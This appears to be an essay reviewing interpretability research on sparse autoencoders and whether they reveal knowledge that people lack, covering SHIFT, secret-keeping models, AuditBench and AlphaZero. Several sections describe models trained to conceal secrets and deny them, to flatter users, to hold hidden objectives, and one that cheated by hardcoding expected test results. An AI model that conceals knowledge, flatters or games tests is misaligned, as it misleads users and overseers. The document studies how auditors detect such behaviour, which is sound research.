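The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier for gender would fit the labels as well as a classifier for profession, just as a human simulator fits them as well as a direct translator. To see what the classifier had learned, they kept a balanced test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

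They then looked for the latents that the classifier relied on. The effect of a latent a on one biography x is

effect = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

where m is the classifier's loss. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and 0.6 once the latent is off, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the effect is about 0.41. Computing this for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated it from gradients. They kept the 67 most important latents.

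Next, they read the passages that most strongly activated each latent and looked at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to a person's profession, mostly because they were about gender, and set those to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original biographies with those latents still off.

The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. Accuracy for gender should be near 50 per cent, because gender does not predict profession in that set. The last column gives the lowest accuracy for profession among the four groups.

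| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the latents that people picked by judgement worked as well as removing those picked using labels, and better for the worst group. After retraining, the classifier matched one trained on balanced data. Latents were essential to the method. When the researchers tried it with single neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

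The result is impressive because the researchers had no labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor until the final test. The essay *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that interpretability is most useful in cases like this, where the data or people's ability to judge a model's behaviour is limited.

A critic of the experiment objected that the people interpreting the latents had seen male nurses after all. They worked from passages in the Pile, a large collection of internet text and books in which people's professions often don't match gender stereotypes. The passages had no labels, but the readers may have learned from them which latents followed gender. Marks and colleagues say in the paper that this step used extra unlabelled text.

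Marks replied that he strongly expected the biographies alone to be enough. Some latents were active only on female pronouns, and a reader could see that in any nurse's biography. Nobody would take seriously the idea that such a latent responds to "she" only when the word refers to a nurse, though this is strictly possible. He accepted that alternatives could be harder to rule out with larger models and subtler behaviour.

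His reply is convincing for gender, although the experiment didn't test it. In a biography, "she" and "hospital" are different words, so a reader can see which one activates a latent even if every nurse is a woman. No such words separate truth from common belief, and the two agree on ordinary statements. To tell a truth latent from a common-belief latent, a reader would need statements about which people are wrong, and would have to know that those people are wrong.

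### Picking a latent and training a probe

Labels can easily return at this stage. To test the quality of their dictionaries, Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks with human labels. For each task, they fitted a small classifier to each latent in turn and kept the latent that did best. They note that this measure rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Searching for a truth latent this way would select for agreement with the people who wrote the labels.

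Selecting a latent this way still creates less pressure to imitate human beliefs than training a probe does. Suppose the dictionary for the SmartVault has a latent for truth and a narrow one for the claim that a green light means a closed door, but none for human belief in general. A probe trained on the 1,000 labels can add the narrow latent to the truth latent and reproduce all 30 labelling mistakes. Someone who can pick only one latent does best with the truth latent, which matches 970 labels. The CoLA experiment, where a single latent beat trained probes on sentences with wrong labels, fits this pattern.

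Picking one latent out of 34 million takes about 25 bits of information, far less than the 190 bits needed to list which 30 labels are wrong, so one choice can't introduce 30 unrelated human errors into the reporter unless some latent already contains them. Picking ten latents takes about 228 bits, which is enough in principle. The more latents people combine to match their own answers, the more choosing latents resembles training.

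If the dictionary contains a latent for human belief, the advantage disappears. That latent matches all 1,000 labels, so a person who chooses by score will pick it, just as gradient descent would move a probe towards it. The benefit of the weaker pressure therefore depends on whether the model learned a simple feature for human belief during pretraining and whether the autoencoder kept that feature as a latent.

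Choosing latents by subject, as in SHIFT, puts much less pressure on the reporter to imitate people. The researchers made 67 decisions about what latents meant, and none required knowing anybody's profession. A reader of Marks's proposal suggested that something similar might work for truth, where a warning sign would be a classifier using a latent for how smart the questioner is to decide what to answer, and not just how to phrase it. People could look for such latents without knowing what causes ulcers. But finding one would not prove that the classifier was imitating people, because a model may have good reasons to consider who is speaking. For example, a doctor's word is usually evidence about an illness.

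## Whether dictionaries reveal knowledge that people lack

The most direct test of label-free training would be whether a dictionary can reveal knowledge in a model that people lack. Such cases are hard to score, because somebody has to know the right answer. Researchers have dealt with this by planting secrets in models and by studying models in fields such as chess, where people can check an answer without relying on common opinion. It helps to compare each result with how well a human simulator would have done, because an answer that somebody could have given from the text alone does not show that the dictionary added anything.

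### A secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the board game Taboo. Each copy learned to give hints about one secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. The word did not appear in the training conversations, so the copy had to infer it from the hints.

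The researchers then tried to recover each word from the model's responses to ten prompts. For the autoencoder, they used a public dictionary of about 16,000 latents and took those with the highest average activation across a response. They compared this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from a middle layer to show which words are likely outputs at that point. The table gives the share of models for which at least one of ten attempts found the word.

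| Method | One guess per attempt | Five guesses per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | – |
| Trick questions | 17.5% | – |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after some play | 70% | – |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | – |
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 35% | 55% |

The best method was in effect a human simulator, because the guessing model read only the hints. The dictionary therefore revealed nothing that a reader couldn't have worked out. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that guessing would work on a model with a concealed objective, and note that the logit lens is well suited to single-word secrets.

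### Secrets that the conversation does not give away

A larger study later that year removed the hints from some of its tests. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a Taboo word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the user's gender. One model gave advice on diet and clothing that suited a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A smaller language model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool.

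Since hundreds of latents may be active at once, the researchers ranked them by

score = average activation × log(1/d)

where d is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the latent is active. A latent with an average activation of 2 that is active on one token in ten scores 4.6. One with an average activation of 1 that is active on one token in ten thousand scores 9.2, so it ranks higher although its activation is weaker. The auditor then received either descriptions of the top latents or the words closest to their directions.

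The table shows results for prompts that asked for the secret outright, and the models usually refused to reveal it. The numbers for the encoded instruction are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses, and the other numbers are percentages of correct guesses.

| What the auditor received besides the exchange | Taboo word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 13 | 50 |
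| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Descriptions of latents | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Words closest to latents | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| An answer that began "My secret is:" | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| The model's guess at the user's next message | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The gender result is good evidence that a dictionary can reveal information that isn't in the visible text. A refusal contains no information about the user, so a human simulator would have to guess and would be right half the time. With descriptions of latents, the auditor was right 87 per cent of the time. On ordinary prompts, the auditor was right 85 per cent of the time with descriptions from the secret-keeping models, but only 50 per cent with descriptions from the original Gemma, so the information came from what the models had learned about the user.

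However, the experiment tests concealment rather than imitation, as with a guard who knows about the theft and denies it, not one who trusts the monitor. Nobody in the exchange was mistaken about the user's gender, so the dictionary had no competing latent for a mistaken belief. The auditor also knew to look for gender, a common concept that a dictionary is likely to have latents for.

Writing the start of the model's answer worked even better than using the dictionary, except on the Taboo word, where no method worked well. It probably worked because the models had learned to withhold the secret only in their usual role as an assistant. This method may be less useful for finding knowledge that people lack, because the model may continue the sentence as a person would.

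### Hidden behaviours

Auditors of a real model won't know in advance what kind of secret to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. A language model acting as an investigator questioned each version with the help of one extra tool, then made ten predictions. The researchers counted a run as a success if any of the ten described the hidden behaviour.

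With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of target.

Dictionaries did help with one behaviour. Some model versions were sceptical of laws on AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one set of runs, the agent found this once in 16 attempts without the dictionary and eight times with it, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. With other tools, it succeeded 14 or 15 times out of 16.

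Useful latents did not always lead to a correct prediction. One version cheated by writing programs that contained the expected test results. The dictionary showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a 2025 audit in which three of four human teams found an objective that a model had been trained to conceal. Human teams can do such an audit only once, since they know the answer afterwards, so it's hard to measure how much any single tool contributed.

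### How the planting affects the result

Planted secrets can make these tools look better than they are. In an earlier draft of their second study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without any unrelated conversation. The activations were then biased towards the secret everywhere, which made methods that read activations unrealistically effective on the Taboo word. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat. *Diff Mining* (2026) illustrates how easy it can be to find traces of a planted secret. It compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after the extra training. For the secret word "smile", this simple comparison turned up "selfies" and "photographers".

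Planting can also make tools look worse. *Pando* (2026) trains models to follow a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car, and tests whether an agent can predict the models' decisions. It argues that failures in this artificial setting are still informative, because methods that fail on an easy case are unlikely to succeed on a real one.

That inference is weaker if the training damaged the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method that compares pairs of answers. The originals had kept about 86 per cent of the base model's chat quality score, but less than half of its natural reasoning score. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), success with the logit lens had a correlation of 0.76 with general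 knowledge.

Wang and colleagues found these links for the logit lens, so the links do not show that dictionaries fail for the same reason. But they are a reason not to treat the poor results in AuditBench as final.

### Models that answer for somebody else

"Quirky" models come closer to the original problem because they give a particular character's mistaken answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alice answers correctly and Bob makes systematic errors. Before the experiments, the researchers considered whether the activations would contain Alice's knowledge at all times or only when she was in the prompt. If they always contained it, a reporter could read the truth even while the model was answering as Bob.

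According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes recovered correct answers from such models when their outputs were wrong. Methods that look for unusual activations have been less reliable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) detected anomalies well on some tasks, but no detector worked across all models and tasks.

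Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, applied sparse autoencoders to quirky models and to TruthfulQA, the set of questions that many people get wrong. Their procedure picks latents that distinguish the correct answer from the alternatives, keeps those that make the model more likely to give the correct answer, and strengthens them while the model responds. These are their accuracies on Llama-3-8B:

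| Method | TruthfulQA | Quirky models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| Probe on latents | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| MechELK | 82.3% | 83.1% |

The top score cannot show that the method reveals hidden knowledge, because the procedure takes the correct answer as an input. A researcher in 1980 would have entered "stress" as the cause of ulcers, and the procedure would have searched for latents that favour that answer.

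The comparison between the two probes is more relevant, since it suggests that latents help on questions that people get wrong. But other numbers in the paper are inconsistent. The six main scores for MechELK average 83.4 per cent, not the reported 84.7, and those for contrast-consistent search average 74.0 per cent, not 78.5. Contrast-consistent search also beat a probe trained on labels, which is surprising because Burns and colleagues found that the labelled probe did much better. Without a replication, the comparison is weak evidence that dictionaries help.

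### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

All the models discussed so far learned from human text. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it had no human games or opinions to imitate, and it plays far better than any person. It's therefore a good place to look for knowledge that people lack.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its activations for such knowledge without using a sparse autoencoder. They looked for sparse directions that could account for the plans AlphaZero chose during its search for a move. For each concept they solved

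minimise ‖v‖₁ such that the concept's constraints hold

where v is the direction. The penalty on v resembles the sparsity penalty in an autoencoder, but it limits how many coordinates one direction uses, not how many latents are active.

The researchers then filtered the directions in two ways. The first filter kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. As a simplified example, suppose activations have three coordinates, and those from human games vary only along the first two. The direction (0.1, 0.2, 0.97) would pass because only about 5 per cent of its squared length is in those two coordinates. The direction (0.8, 0.6, 0.05) would fail because it lies almost entirely within them. The second filter kept a direction only if a different AI system could learn the concept from examples and then use it to choose better moves.

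Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and tried new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook on one side of the board, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side.

This is the clearest case in which researchers have extracted knowledge from a network's activations that leading experts lacked. It also shows that a direction can represent such knowledge, though the method wouldn't have found concepts encoded in more complicated ways. The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable stand-in for good play because AlphaZero is so much stronger than its pupils. Agreement with a language model would be very little evidence that its opinions on medicine are correct.

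The novelty filter would be the most useful part against human simulators, because it removes what people already know without anyone having to judge it. But it needs a large body of behaviour that does not come from people. AlphaZero produced this by playing itself, whereas even the text a pretrained language model writes repeats human beliefs.

### Dictionaries for chess

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained sparse dictionaries on Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. These dictionaries differ from autoencoders in that they predict the output of each part of the network from its input. The researchers then wrote rules for what some latents seemed to detect and checked those rules on real positions.

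| What the latent seems to detect | Rule holds when the latent is active | Latent is active when the rule holds |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A pawn's capture of an opposing piece | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A checkmate threat by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The simplest concepts matched almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues attribute the low figures for tactical concepts in the last column to latents that are more specific than the rules. This is plausible because a dictionary often splits a broad concept. But when a latent is active and the rule does not hold, the cause could be noise, a badly written rule, or a pattern that chess players have never named, so a latent for an unknown idea would look like an imperfect latent for a known one.

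Their list contains 21 latents, out of more than 16,000 in a layer. These were selected as interpretable examples, so we can't infer from them what share of the dictionary matches known chess concepts, or what the rest represent. Three players also rated the consistency of the latents' activations from 1 to 5. One main type of latent scored 4.15, and the network's individual neurons scored 2.05. These ratings show that people can recognise the patterns, but a valuable concept that people lack might well get a low rating.

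Human play also influenced these dictionaries, because the researchers trained them on positions from games on the website Lichess. If Leela has concepts that matter mostly in positions people seldom reach, training would have done little to produce latents for them.

The main case study found a mistake rather than new knowledge. White could give checkmate in one move, but Leela assigned that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and another move 35.8 per cent. The researchers followed the latents through the network and found that it gave too much weight to a pawn's defence.

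Other studies of games also tend to start from human concepts. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trains autoencoders on chess and Othello models at layers where probes can already recover the board state. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the latents of a game-playing agent with human-defined concepts, such as the shape the agent selected. Its autoencoder is trained to predict the agent's actions as well as to reconstruct activations.

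*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) goes further and reports discovering new strategic concepts in Leela. It builds on the AlphaZero study, whose test with grandmasters would be a good way to check such claims.

### Proteins, programs and rewards

Models of proteins and genomes learn from sequences that evolution produced, so they have no human opinions to imitate. Peng and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on protein models yielded latents that predict physical properties, such as whether a protein stays stable when heated. Matching a latent to a database entry only confirms what biologists know. But if a latent without a match predicts stability, a laboratory can test the prediction by measuring new proteins, without relying on what biologists already believed.

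Running a program provides a similar check. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for latents that distinguish correct code from incorrect code. The best latents for detecting errors had an F1 score of 0.821, while the best for detecting correct code had only 0.504. F1 combines the share of a latent's detections that are right with the share of real cases it detects. The paper concludes that the model represents errors as anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness.

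The gap in scores may simply reflect the share of programs that were wrong. Both kinds of latent had an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. If 70 per cent of the programs were wrong, a rule that called every program wrong would get an F1 of 0.82, while a rule that called every program correct would get 0.46. Still, the latents for correct code responded to formatting, and the ones for errors also responded to foreign words. A latent that responds to whatever is unusual would be a poor guide to surprising truths, because it may respond to a true statement that nobody believes as strongly as to a false one.

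Developers now train many language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as a correct final answer. This could give a model knowledge that its pretraining text lacked. To find what this training added, researchers use crosscoders, which encode the activations of two models in one shared dictionary.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) studies a type of crosscoder that reserves part of the dictionary for each model, and traces learned tool use to a single latent. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trains its crosscoders on 200 million tokens of reasoning by the model DeepSeek-R1 and 200 million tokens of general text.

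Crosscoders could serve the same purpose as the novelty filter for AlphaZero. Features for human beliefs learned in pretraining should appear in both models, while knowledge gained from rewards should appear mainly in the later model's latents. But people already understand tool use, so the result shows that a crosscoder can isolate a skill the model has newly learned, not that it can uncover knowledge people lack.

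Rewards can mislead researchers as well. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B and compares 1,000 pieces of high-reward reasoning with 1,000 pieces of low-reward reasoning. The reward affects only the choice of texts, not the autoencoder's loss. But a latent could separate the two groups by responding to whether a solution is complete rather than whether the reasoning is good, which is the confound named in the title. If the rewards come from human ratings instead of checked answers, choosing texts by reward also reintroduces human judgement.

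### When the concept is already known

Many practical tasks need a detector for a concept that people can name, and simple methods have generally done better at these tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets by simulating a user who picked the best method for each one on held-out data. When they added probes on latents to the options, the user picked them for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The probes also didn't help on average when data were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other.

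Much of an apparent gain for sparse autoencoder probes disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the ordinary probes they were compared with. The autoencoder probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets when they used only a text's last token, and on 19.6 per cent when they used each latent's highest value across the whole text. The second figure fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes also had a good way to use the whole text.

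In one of their examples, a latent that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A latent that seems to detect truth could likewise work on the statements used to choose it and fail on unfamiliar ones.

These comparisons provide little evidence about imitation, because the scores measure agreement with answers people already accept. The test on mislabelled grammar sentences is an exception.

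### The case for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are better suited to listing concepts when nobody can name the right one in advance, and that such results do not count against this use. In a separate test with 500 named concepts, logistic regression and asking a language model also detected concepts better than an autoencoder did. They find this unsurprising because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

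In one study, researchers trained an autoencoder on news headlines, picked the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and described those latents in words. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an autoencoder. In another study, Anthropic researchers examined how a model wrote a rhyme for "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

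Researchers can also check a concept after finding it, so even an unreliable latent can lead to a sound discovery. For example, they can mark which headlines are about protests and see whether those get more readers, without relying on the latent again.

The argument is convincing for these uses, but it offers only limited help with truth. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher cannot name it beforehand, even if the concept is familiar, like surprise in a headline. People can already name the concept of truth, so looking for a truth latent is the kind of task on which dictionaries have done worse.

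People also often lack a fact rather than a concept. Doctors in 1980 knew about ulcers, stress and bacteria, but they did not know whether stress or bacteria caused most ulcers. A list of concepts could include all three without answering that question. A latent for the link between bacteria and ulcers would be more useful, but it would still only suggest an experiment. The headline study could check its ideas against the number of readers, which does not depend on what researchers believe.

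Laboratories seem to use dictionaries in much this way. After the poor results with known concepts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give autoencoders lower priority. The team still released a new collection of them that year, Gemma Scope 2, and *The Model Organism Lottery* uses it to look for planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, include autoencoders among many auditing tools and cite other researchers who have used autoencoders to expose features linked to problematic behaviour. An auditor can follow up such a clue by questioning the model, but if the clue concerns a fact about the world that nobody knows, somebody has to test whether it is true.
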